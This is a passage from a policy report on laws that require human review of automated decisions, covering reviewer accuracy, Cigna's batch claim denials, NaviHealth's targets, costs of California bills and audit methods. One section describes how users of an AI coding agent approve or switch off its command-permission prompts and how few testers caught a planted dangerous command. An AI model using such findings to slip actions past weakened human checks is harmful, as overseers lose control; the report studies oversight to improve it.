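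Results seem to depend on how people and machines share the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this is only a correlation. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing the machine's. An employer could do this cheaply by having the manager write down an assessment of the packer's work before opening the score.

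Reviewers also do better when they can check the machine's reasons against the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for courts reviewing debt claims that the debtor has not answered. For each legal requirement, the assistant gives a recommendation and highlights the passages in the case file that support it. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who did not. The gains were largest where the students had to search through many documents. An explanation that directs people to the evidence gives them a way to find the machine's errors, whereas one that only describes the machine's reasoning may just make it more persuasive. This difference may explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with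 larger gains, while some of Green's sources found that they did harm.

The same study also shows how people perform without a machine. The researchers audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor. They found that 4% had defects serious enough that the creditor should have lost, and that in another 10% the court should have awarded less. The court's lawyers had about four minutes for each case, and the average file was 55 pages long. Legislators worried about a machine's error rate should compare it with human error rates like these.

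### When the machine is better than its reviewer

Organisations tend to buy software for tasks it does better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Green points out that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Suppose the software judges 95% of workers correctly and the manager, judging independently, gets 80% right. Over 1,000 cases they disagree 230 times, and the software is right in 190 of these and the manager in 40. If she always insists on her own view, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and if she always gives way, it doesn't change. To improve the decisions, she has to recognise the 40 cases in which she is right and the software is wrong. If the software improves to 99%, they still disagree 206 times, but she is right in only eight.

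As software improves, the human reviewer becomes less useful, but decisions don't necessarily get worse. They can improve and still fall further behind what the software would have achieved alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, people gained 24 percentage points from GPT-4o and 16 from the weaker model. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further than the evidence when they infer from the 2024 review that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

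The manager is most likely to recognise the 40 cases when she knows something the software doesn't, such as that the packer was in hospital. She then has a specific reason to think the software is wrong, even if she is no better than it at predicting who will be a good worker. This is a reason to prefer laws like California's SB 947, which directs the manager to look for separate evidence, over laws that only require her to be able to override the score.

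That advantage may not last, because an employer could give the software the sick notes and the shift leader's comments, which would leave the manager less to add. Even in the radiology study, an ideal combination of the radiologist's judgment and the AI's prediction would have been only slightly more accurate than the AI alone, scoring 0.88 instead of 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For tasks like this, requiring a reviewer could improve accuracy a little at best, so the case for doing so would have to rest mainly on other grounds, such as accountability or the right to a hearing.

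### What researchers have not tested

None of these studies measured the effect of a human-in-the-loop law. To do that, researchers would have to compare organisations that must use reviewers with similar ones that are free to automate. The bail study comes closest because it examines real cases in which a judge had the final say, but it covers only one city and one kind of decision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

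Artificial tasks could make reviewers look better or worse than they are. In the EduPanel test, about a quarter of the outputs that experts checked contained a planted error. A manager who sees one error in 500 outputs may stop looking for them, especially with a long queue and a boss who dislikes delays. But a recruiter with ten years at a company knows things about its jobs that no participant in an online experiment could.

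The machines in these studies are also old or simple by the standards of December 2026. The bail tool adds up points, the Commission's hiring software was trained on data from only 528 people, and GPT-4o is several generations behind the current models. Newer systems probably make fewer errors on the same tasks, which would reduce what a reviewer can add. But employers also use them for harder work, such as running a whole recruitment process, and nobody has good figures for either measure on that work.

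The new laws could help fill the gap. Those of Colorado, California and the EU take effect at different times in 2027, so researchers will be able to compare employers before and after each date and across borders. They will need records of what the software recommended, what the reviewer decided and which was right. The last will be the hardest to get.

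## Why required reviews become formalities

An organisation can satisfy the wording of a review duty without anyone examining the case. It needs only a person with a suitable job title, a screen that shows the system's recommendation, and a log of that person's approvals. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" to mean reassuring people that a system has a "human in the loop" without evidence that the human affects the outcome. Companies seldom need to plan an empty review, because ordinary decisions about staffing, targets and software can turn a genuine one into a formality.

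### Cigna's bulk denials

The best-documented example is the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from 2022. Over two months, Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the procedure on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure acceptable. If they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs the denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so Cigna needed the signatures. Former Cigna doctors said they signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Another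 director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even over 40 eight-hour days with no other work, that is less than ten seconds per claim.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so successful appeals would reveal only a small share of its mistakes.

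The system made financial sense only if the reviews were quick. According to former executives, an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many small claims instead. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than a proper review would have cost. The duty to review had therefore protected patients by making small denials unprofitable. Batch signing removed that protection, although every letter still had a doctor's name on it.

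Cigna disputes this account. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it argues that PxDx was designed to speed up approvals and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The company has a point that a doctor needs little time to confirm that a diagnosis is missing from a list, but that check doesn't establish whether a test was medically necessary. Medical necessity can depend on the patient, as it did for van Terheyden.

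Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met that promise. In March 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the judge was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible case. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits, along with three plaintiffs whose requests had not gone through PxDx. The surviving claims allege that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law.

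By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to spend until March 2027 filing arguments about whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. By then, someone whose claim Cigna denied in early 2022 will have waited more than five years for a court to decide whether the doctor's review was adequate. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

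### Too many cases and too few errors

Suppose the warehouse company's software recommends warnings, shift changes and dismissals, and one manager has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day. If she takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. That is 60 times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent, but not long enough to read the packer's file and telephone the hospital. If a proper review takes ten minutes, she can do 48 a day, and the company needs nine managers to review all 400. If she is the only reviewer, most of her approvals will be formalities, however conscientious she is.

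The software's accuracy also affects her attention. If it errs once in 100 cases, she sees four errors a day, but at one in 10,000 she sees one every 25 working days. At the lower rate, she could approve everything and be right 99.99% of the time, and her employer would have no obvious reason to complain.

At that error rate, trying harder might not improve her decisions. Suppose she catches 44% of errors, as the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos did. By the formula used for those experts, she would still have to wrongly reverse fewer than about one in 23,000 correct recommendations to do more good than harm, and hardly anyone is that reliable.

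AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, provide some evidence of how people respond to long runs of harmless requests. Many of these agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. About 62% of users have at some point turned off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

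Most commands are safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. To test whether reviewers catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each one's session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

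Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. The decline over a session is consistent with harmless requests wearing down attention, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly.

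Users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. Some of the rejected plans must have been safe but not what the user wanted. Even so, users seem willing to read something that comes up less often and matters more to them.

### Targets and the cost of disagreeing

A reviewer with enough time may still have reasons to agree with the machine. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. The company's case managers collected medical records and either pressed for more care or recommended that payment stop. One of its doctors made the final decision.

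In articles for the health news site STAT, collected in *Finalist*, Ross and Herman (2023) describe internal documents that set targets for the case managers. In 2022, the total length of patients' stays had to be within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023, the limit was less than 1%. A case manager with 27 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, would have 459 predicted days and fewer than five to spare. One patient who needed five more days would put the case manager over the limit, unless others left early.

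The case managers could still ask for more time for a patient, but former employees said those who missed the target risked discipline. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her for missing several goals, including this target and paperwork deadlines. Former employees also said supervisors wanted an explanation when staff departed from the prediction. Having to explain makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If the warehouse manager has to spend five minutes justifying each override, she loses time she could have spent on four other cases.

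The doctors above the case managers didn't necessarily correct the problem. When staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for further care, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The staff knew most about the patients but had a reason to follow the algorithm, and the doctor who had the authority to depart from it may not have read what they wrote. Adding a second reviewer does little good if neither reviewer has both the information and the freedom to use it.

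UnitedHealth says NaviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It says medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the target was one of several performance measures. The accounts of discipline come from a few former employees, but the documents support what they say about the targets. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that a lawsuit over the algorithm, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information.

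### Missing information and lost skill

More time and a friendlier boss don't help a reviewer who lacks the information to spot a mistake. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims sent to them for denial lacked information as basic as the patient's gender. The warehouse manager has the same problem if her screen shows the packer's absences but not the letter from the hospital. She could ask for the letter only if something on the screen made her suspect it existed. The company and its software provider decide what she sees, and they may do so without asking any reviewer what information the job requires.

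Reviewers can also become worse at the job by relying on the software. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think a problem through. This reliance made them less able to spot even obvious errors when the tools later gave wrong guidance. The article is an opinion piece that summarises Spatola's own research, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in any workplace.

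A manager who has always worked with the software may never have learned to judge a case alone. Reviewing its decisions won't teach her much if it errs only once in 10,000 cases. If she reviews 100,000 cases a year, she encounters about ten errors, and she learns of the ones she missed only if someone complains.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

A review that achieves nothing can still be useful to the organisation, because it supplies someone to blame. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the company. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely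 practised. Much of the blame went to them, although the automation had contributed to both the emergency and their lack of practice.

Reviewers in offices can end up in the same position. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried the name of a medical director who had not designed the PxDx list or the process for signing in batches. Lynch said that patients' relatives screamed at her over payment decisions that a NaviHealth doctor would make. But reviewers are not always blamed. The patients in the Cigna case sued the company rather than its doctors, which makes sense because only the company could have changed the process.

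Crootof and colleagues attribute badly designed review jobs partly to the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists engineers once used to divide work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A legislator who falls into the trap sees that software handles unusual circumstances badly and people handle them well, and so adds a person. But a manager who can understand unusual circumstances well in an hour's conversation may not be able to do so in 72 seconds with a score already on the screen.

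They recommend that lawmakers regulate the person and the machine as one system, and cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have done this successfully. A legislator writing rules for the warehouse would first have to decide what the manager is there to do. If she is there to notice facts that the software lacks, the rules should cover what her screen shows, how many cases she gets and how the company calculates her bonus.

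### Why override rates are not enough

Regulators who suspect rubber-stamping often look at how many recommendations reviewers reject, because this number is easy to get from a log, but it doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and two reviewers each reverse 30, an override rate of 3%. The careful reviewer reverses the 30 wrong ones, while the careless one, who knows that the company expects some disagreement, picks 30 at random. On average, she corrects one error and creates 29 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 30 to about 58.

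A reversal rate of zero is also hard to interpret when errors are rare. If the software errs once in 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer with 400 cases a day will reverse one recommendation every 25 days on average. Because errors don't arrive at regular intervals, about 37% of 25-day periods will contain none, and her log for those periods will look the same as that of a manager who approves every recommendation without reading the case.

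The time spent on each case is better evidence, but it can only show that a review was bad. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so logged times that short would show that the reviewers didn't read the files. A logged time of two minutes per case proves much less, because the reviewer might have spent it doing something else.

### How to make review real

One remedy, which experiments in Green's survey support, is to have the manager write down her own judgment before she sees the software's. This leaves a record of what she thought independently. But she then has to assess every case herself, which she can't do 400 times a day. The company could reserve this method for dismissals and let the software handle shift changes with less supervision. It would also have to check the managers' initial judgments, since a hurried manager could type "satisfactory" every time.

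Planted test cases can show whether she is paying attention. If the company adds one false recommendation a day, she will see about 250 a year, on top of the ten or so real errors. That is enough to estimate the share she catches to within about six percentage points, or about four if she does as badly as Anthropic's testers. Spatola also recommends testing whether people can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the company must ensure that no false dismissal takes effect. Anthropic used its planted command to measure vigilance but did not test whether regular planting improves it.

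Limiting workload is the most direct way to address volume. A regulator could time some careful reviews and set the daily maximum accordingly. The decline in Anthropic's experiment suggests also limiting how many cases a reviewer handles in a row, though the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention. Another approach, suggested by the figures on plans, is to give people fewer, larger decisions. A workload limit gives reviewers time for a proper review, but some will use that time for something else.

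Reviewers who disagree with the software also need protection. The NaviHealth accounts suggest that a ban on dismissing or disciplining them, like the one in the EU's Platform Work Directive, may not be enough, because the prospect of a low performance rating or an awkward meeting for missing a target can discourage disagreement long before anyone faces dismissal. A stronger rule would ban targets based on how closely reviewers follow the software, and would require them to justify agreement in writing as fully as disagreement. The evidence for this remedy is weaker than for the others because it is mostly what former employees told reporters.

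Finally, the company can have a second person re-examine a random sample of cases without seeing what the software or the manager decided. The sample should include overrides, to check whether the manager corrected errors or created them, and agreements, to find the errors she missed. If 1% of her approvals are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 is wrong, the same chance requires about 30,000 cases, or 75 days of her work. Audits therefore work well for finding common errors, while planted cases are more practical for testing her on rare ones. An auditor who works from the same file as the manager will also miss the packer's stay in hospital, so some audits should start with a call to the worker.

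## What a required human review costs

Most ways of making a review genuine also make it more expensive. For example, a manager who phones the hospital and writes down her own view before seeing the AI's score gets through far fewer cases in a day. Whether that money is well spent depends on what the review prevents, and officials who estimate the cost of these laws have rarely tried to measure that.

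### Where the money goes

The most visible cost is reviewers' time, which rises with the number of cases. At $60 an hour including overheads, a six-minute review costs $6. A half-hour review for each of the 2,800 applicants the supermarket chain rejects in Denver would take 1,400 hours and cost $84,000. If the chain reviewed only on request and 5% of them asked, the cost would be $4,200, partly because many people with good grounds for a review never ask for one.

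Delay can be a greater burden than the review. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each case finishes 80 in an eight-hour day. If 100 arrive every day, then after 50 working days a new case waits behind 1,000 others, or two and a half weeks of work. Most of this burden falls on the people waiting. The Judicial Council of California opposed a bill on automated decisions in a letter, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan), as amended July 17, 2025* (2025), warning that if courts had to do without their software, defendants would wait longer for bail decisions and so spend longer in jail.

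The cost of paperwork and audits depends much less on the number of cases. A company has to work out which of its systems the law covers, write notices, change its software and keep records, whether it decides 500 cases a year or 100,000.

The remaining cost is indirect and arises when a reviewer overturns a correct output. The warehouse then keeps a worker it had good reason to dismiss, or a bank lends to someone who cannot repay.

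### When review pays

The earlier formula for whether review reduces errors can be extended to include money. Review pays when

e × c × L > (1 − e) × f × L + r

where e, c and f are, as before, the machine's error rate, the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs wrongly overturned. L is the loss from one mistaken decision and r is the cost of reviewing one case.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year and has someone review each one for six minutes at $60 an hour, which costs $600,000. The software is wrong in 2% of cases, the reviewers catch 30% of those errors, and each mistaken decision costs somebody $5,000. These numbers are illustrative. The result depends heavily on how often the reviewers overturn correct outputs:

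| | 1% of correct outputs overturned | 0.2% of correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 600 errors caught | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Loss from wrong overrides | $4,900,000 (980 cases) | $980,000 (196 cases) |
| Reviewers' time | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Net result | −$2,500,000 | +$1,420,000 |

The review breaks even when reviewers wrongly overturn about 0.49% of correct outputs. Doubling reviewers' wages would add about as much to the review's net cost as raising that rate by an eighth of a percentage point. A company that cuts its review budget by hiring less careful people could easily lose more than it saves. Even the 1% rate may be too low, since the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 10% of the correct ones.

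At the lower override rate, human review costs more than it saves when a mistaken decision costs less than about $1,500. This is a reason to require review for decisions about dismissals and surgery but not for those about store credit cards.

The two kinds of mistake may also have different costs. If wrongly keeping a worker costs the warehouse $1,000 while wrongly dismissing one still costs $5,000, the reviewers in the first column lose only $980,000 through wrong overrides, and their work produces a gain of $1.42 million. A legislature that thinks wrongly dismissing a worker is five times as bad as wrongly keeping one can therefore reasonably require a review that would lose money if the two mistakes were equally costly.

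A longer review can be worth its cost if few decisions need it. Under California's SB 947, an employer that relies primarily on software to dismiss someone must have a person investigate independently. A four-hour investigation would cost $240. Ignoring cases where the investigator wrongly overrides the software, that is worthwhile if it prevents one $5,000 mistake in about every 20 cases. Some workers would lose more than $5,000. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) cites a California software developer dismissed by an employer's system because of a data error. The developer missed three weeks of paid work before the employer corrected the mistake.

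### What being heard is worth

People may value a hearing even if it doesn't change the result. The review that loses $2.5 million would break even if the hearing were worth $25 to each of the 100,000 people. That amount seems plausible for someone about to lose a job or a home, but less so for someone refused a store card.

But a six-minute check by a stranger who never contacts the packer gives the packer little chance to be heard. For a real hearing, the reviewer would have to ask for the packer's side and read the reply, which might take half an hour and cost $30 instead of $6. The value of being heard is therefore mainly a reason to require the more expensive kind of review. People who believe that a machine should never decide someone's fate will reject this calculation entirely.

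### California's estimates for AB 1018

The largest official cost estimates concern AB 1018, a California bill. The 2025 version would have required businesses and public bodies to tell people when an automated system made or facilitated a consequential decision about them. It would also have let people correct wrong data and appeal the decision. Developers would have had to assess their systems every year and, from 2030, submit to outside audits.

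According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025), complying with the bill might have cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and local agencies possibly a similar amount. UC Health, the University of California's health system, expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards.

The agencies made these estimates themselves, and they disagreed about what the bill covered. The State Water Board thought the bill could apply to Excel workbooks and predicted costs in the millions every year. The prison department said it used no automated decision systems and expected no immediate costs, although it uses several tools that score prisoners' risk of reoffending. It said the costs could be significant if the bill applied to those tools.

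None of the agencies gave a separate cost estimate for human review. UC Health's figure covers audits, administration, training and changes to its systems. The State Controller's Office planned for seven temporary posts, followed by four permanent ones at $761,000 a year, but these were for information security staff. The state's health and human services agency said its costs would depend partly on appeals processes that it had not yet worked out.

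The Judicial Council of California came closest to pricing human labour. It estimated that complying would cost the courts $200 million to $300 million a year, while giving up their automated tools and doing the work by hand would cost $120 million to more than $200 million a year. On these figures, the courts might save money by going back to manual work.

Neither figure measures the cost of adding human review, however, because California's judges already decide who gets bail, whether or not they see a risk score. The compliance costs came from work such as evaluating each tool and connecting all the trial courts to one data system. The figure for manual work was the cost of replacing the tools, not of having people check them. The council was also asking for an exemption, so it had an interest in high estimates.

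In the Senate analysis, a coalition of financial firms said that appeals would require a kind of manual underwriting that the mortgage industry has not regularly used for nearly three decades. If the coalition is right, reviews would be very expensive at first because lenders would have to train people to do this work.

Bauer-Kahan postponed the bill until 2026 to allow more talks with the governor and more than 70 opponents (CalMatters, 2025). She narrowed it in August 2026. According to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), the amendments removed the impact assessments and audits but kept rights to correction or reconsideration, generally for people who received an adverse outcome. The bill was ready for a third reading in the Senate on 30 August (CalMatters, *AB 1018*, 2026), but it missed the end-of-session deadline and is dead,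 according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

The 2025 estimates therefore cover a much broader bill than the version that finally failed. An estimate for the narrower version would have been closer to the cost of review itself. In *Floor Alert* (2026), opponents led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) list eight kinds of cost that remained in that version, but give no amounts. Only one of the eight, handling corrections and appeals, clearly involves looking at a case again.

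Estimates for employment bills have the same gap. For SB 947, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment reports that the state's labour department expected administrative costs of at least millions of dollars a year, and that a day in court costs about $10,500. The committee gives no figure for the hours employers would spend on investigations. An earlier California Legislature analysis of SB 7, a 2025 employment bill, called the cost to state agencies likely significant but unknown, because nobody knew how many agencies used such systems.

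### The privacy agency's assessment

The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) gave a more exact figure for its own rules on automated decisions. It assumed that a business would need four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days to comply, which comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 at a software developer's wage of $91.14 an hour. The agency didn't know how many businesses used the technology for the purposes its rules covered, so it averaged three scenarios to estimate a total cost of $835 million in the first year.

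The agency's estimate mostly covers building notices, opt-outs and ways for people to request information. It leaves out the hours staff would spend on appeals and on manually deciding the cases of people who opt out. CMC (2024), in a critique commissioned by industry, called the agency's estimates seriously understated, partly because they ignored how consumers and businesses would respond to the rules. CMC's clients opposed the rules, but the objection is fair, because if a tenth of a bank's customers opt out of automated decisions, the bank needs staff to decide their cases.

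In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which cut its first-year cost estimate from $834 million to $143 million, LAist reports. The agency then expected the rules to cover 5,233 businesses and cost them $447.7 million over ten years, or about $86,000 each (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). That was 9% of the cost of the whole package of privacy rules. Cybersecurity audits made up 71%, so using the package's $4.8 billion total as the cost of human oversight would greatly overstate it.

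The first-year saving came almost entirely from covering fewer businesses, since the cost for each one stayed at about $27,000. A business can now avoid the rules by having a person actually make the decision. The agency does not count that person's wages, which is correct if the business already employed someone to make these decisions. But a business that hires reviewers to stay outside the rules could spend much more than $27,000. In the example of 100,000 decisions, it would spend $600,000 a year.

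The agency expects the package to bring $282 billion of benefits over ten years, all from preventing losses to cybercrime, and attributes these to the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It says that the rules on automated decisions also have benefits, but it could not quantify them, so it gives a dollar figure only for those rules' cost.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it made a separate estimate for human oversight, which it expected to cost a company using a high-risk system roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. At €50 an hour, this would pay for at most 1,600 six-minute reviews, about half of what the supermarket chain would need for its 3,000 applicants. The estimate makes more sense for a law that requires someone to supervise a system than for one that requires someone to examine every case. It is also more than five years old and predates the Act's final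 text.

### An estimate by language models

Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, asked four language models (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to estimate how many hours of work AB 1018 would require from a business that developed or used an automated system. The models also chose the hourly wages. Rinehart then calculated the cost over ten years, discounting future costs. Most of the totals were between $2 million and $6 million per business.

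The full range was much wider, from $620,000 to $8.3 million, a 13.4-fold difference. Rinehart acknowledges this uncertainty and several other weaknesses. The models made different assumptions about wages, and Grok's final rates didn't match its own breakdown. To estimate the cost to the whole state, Rinehart matched the models' lists of affected industries with broad categories in official statistics, which included businesses the bill would not have covered. The totals reached billions or low trillions of dollars even on the assumption that only 5% of businesses had to comply, and Rinehart says they are certain to be too high.

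The highest first-year cost for a developer was $132,000, so a total of $8.3 million must come mostly from later years. In earlier work, Rinehart found that language models' estimates were usually close to official ones for the first year but much higher after that. Rinehart took this as a sign that official estimates are too low, but the models' estimates could equally be too high. Nobody has compared the models' estimates with what businesses actually spent.

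The article's figures cover the whole bill, including the impact assessments and audits that the 2026 amendments removed, although it presents them as the hidden price of requiring human oversight. A business could spend millions on those assessments and audits without anyone reviewing a decision. The lower end of Rinehart's main range is also more than 20 times the privacy agency's figure of $86,000. AB 1018 was broader than the agency's rules, which would explain some of the gap, but two methods with such different results are a poor basis for any claim about what human review costs.

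### Why checking may become the scarce part

Even if review is affordable now, it may take up a growing share of the cost of each decision. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes this argument about the transition to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task falls rapidly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because it depends on human time and experience.

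Suppose a supervisor used to spend half an hour assessing a worker, at a cost of $30, and a manager spent six minutes checking the assessment, at a cost of $6. Checking was a sixth of the total cost. If software makes the assessment for 10 cents, checking becomes 98% of the total. Making the software ten times cheaper would reduce the total only from $6.10 to $6.01. An employer who wants to save much more has to cut the checking.

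Catalini and colleagues argue that this explains which AI products people adopted first. Users could judge a picture or a short piece of code in seconds, so checking took little effort compared with what they gained. Longer and more serious tasks are harder to check. The paper uses the term "runaway risk zone" for work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies can profit from using unverified output for such work because they keep the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

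The warehouse company could be in this position. If it bears only $500 of the $5,000 loss from each mistaken dismissal, the 600 errors its reviewers catch save it $300,000, half of what it pays the reviewers. It would then have a financial reason to drop the review, even if the review were worth $1.42 million to everyone together. A legal duty to review can correct this. So can making the company pay for the whole loss, which would also give it a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent mistakes.

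The supply of competent reviewers may also shrink. A company that automates its junior jobs stops training its future reviewers, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". They also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experienced staff help train their replacements by turning what they know into data. They warn that using one AI to check another, instead of relying on human reviewers, can create false confidence when the two agree, because they may share blind spots.

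This model is theoretical and doesn't measure how quickly either cost is changing. Checking can also become cheaper. The assistant that helped law students review debt cases made them about a quarter faster, and a similar improvement would cut the $600,000 review bill to roughly $450,000. That is a useful saving, but proportionally far smaller than the fall from $30 to 10 cents in the example above.

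Human review can also cost more than it saves. In the example of 100,000 decisions, a $6 review cannot pay for itself once the software errs in fewer than 0.4% of cases, even if the reviewer never overturns a correct output. If a single error costs $500,000, the same review can still be worthwhile when the software errs only once in 25,000 cases. The argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore supports saving scarce human attention for decisions where a mistake would be very costly, rather than spending six minutes on every decision.

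### Who pays

The paperwork is hardest on small firms. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the ongoing cost of its whole package of regulations at $16,377 a year for a small business and $20,431 for a typical one. The small business pays 80% as much, though it probably has far fewer customers. The automated-decision rules cost $27,000 in the first year, which is 27 cents per decision for a business that makes 100,000 decisions and about $55 for one that makes 500.

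Reviewers' time costs roughly $6 per case for either business. Legislators who want to help small firms could therefore do more by simplifying the notices and records than by exempting those firms from human review. Small firms may still have trouble finding a suitable reviewer, since one with five employees may have nobody as independent of the original decision-maker as was preferred in Colorado's August draft.

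Businesses will pass on some of these costs through higher prices or lower wages. In its statement, the privacy agency lists the amount individuals will pay as unknown. When public bodies have to comply, taxpayers pay, or the service gets worse. California's courts run an online tool that lets drivers who cannot afford a traffic fine ask for a reduction. The Judicial Council of California warned that without money to make the tool comply with AB 1018, thousands of drivers would have to come to court instead.

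Review can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Rinehart suggests that a small bank might give up automated credit scoring rather than pay $3 million to comply, and so lend less to people who already struggle to borrow. The article offers no evidence that a bank has done so, and the $3 million comes from the same unreliable estimates. But the mechanism is plausible for small loans. A lender that expects to earn $40 on a loan can afford a six-minute check but not an hour of manual underwriting at $60. It may stop offering such loans, which would leave people who wanted one with no refusal to appeal.

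Going without review also costs people money, as it did the claimants whom Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly accused of fraud.

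## Whether places with these rules lose business

A rule that raises the cost of decisions in one place may give companies a reason to do business elsewhere. Governments take this risk seriously, and several have delayed or weakened human-in-the-loop laws since 2025. But nobody has measured how much business a place has lost by requiring human review. The closest evidence comes from privacy law, late product launches and driverless vehicles, and only the vehicle rules require a person.

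### How a rule could drive business away

The most visible loss would be a company moving away, but threats to leave are easier to find than departures. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. The organisation behind the survey pointed to shortages of investment and specialist staff, which changing the rules on automated decisions would not fix.

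A company can also stay where it is but release a product late, or not at all, in the place with the rule. Local employers and banks may then adopt AI more slowly, either because they can't buy the product or because the required review cancels out much of the saving. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers slower adoption the greatest danger of state AI laws and compares it to slowing the spread of electricity or computers. The losses would be hard to count because they would include projects that nobody started. The institute cites forecasts that AI could raise world output by 2–10%, but those forecasts don't estimate how much of that gain a review requirement would take away.

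If an exporter must pay for reviews and its foreign competitors do not, it has to charge more or accept a lower profit. Whether this happens depends mainly on the law's territorial scope.

### Whose location counts

A human-in-the-loop law can apply based on where the affected person is or where the company is. The first kind resembles a sales tax, which covers everything shoppers buy in a state, so a shop can't avoid it by importing its goods. The second resembles a tax on local factories, which producers can escape by moving.

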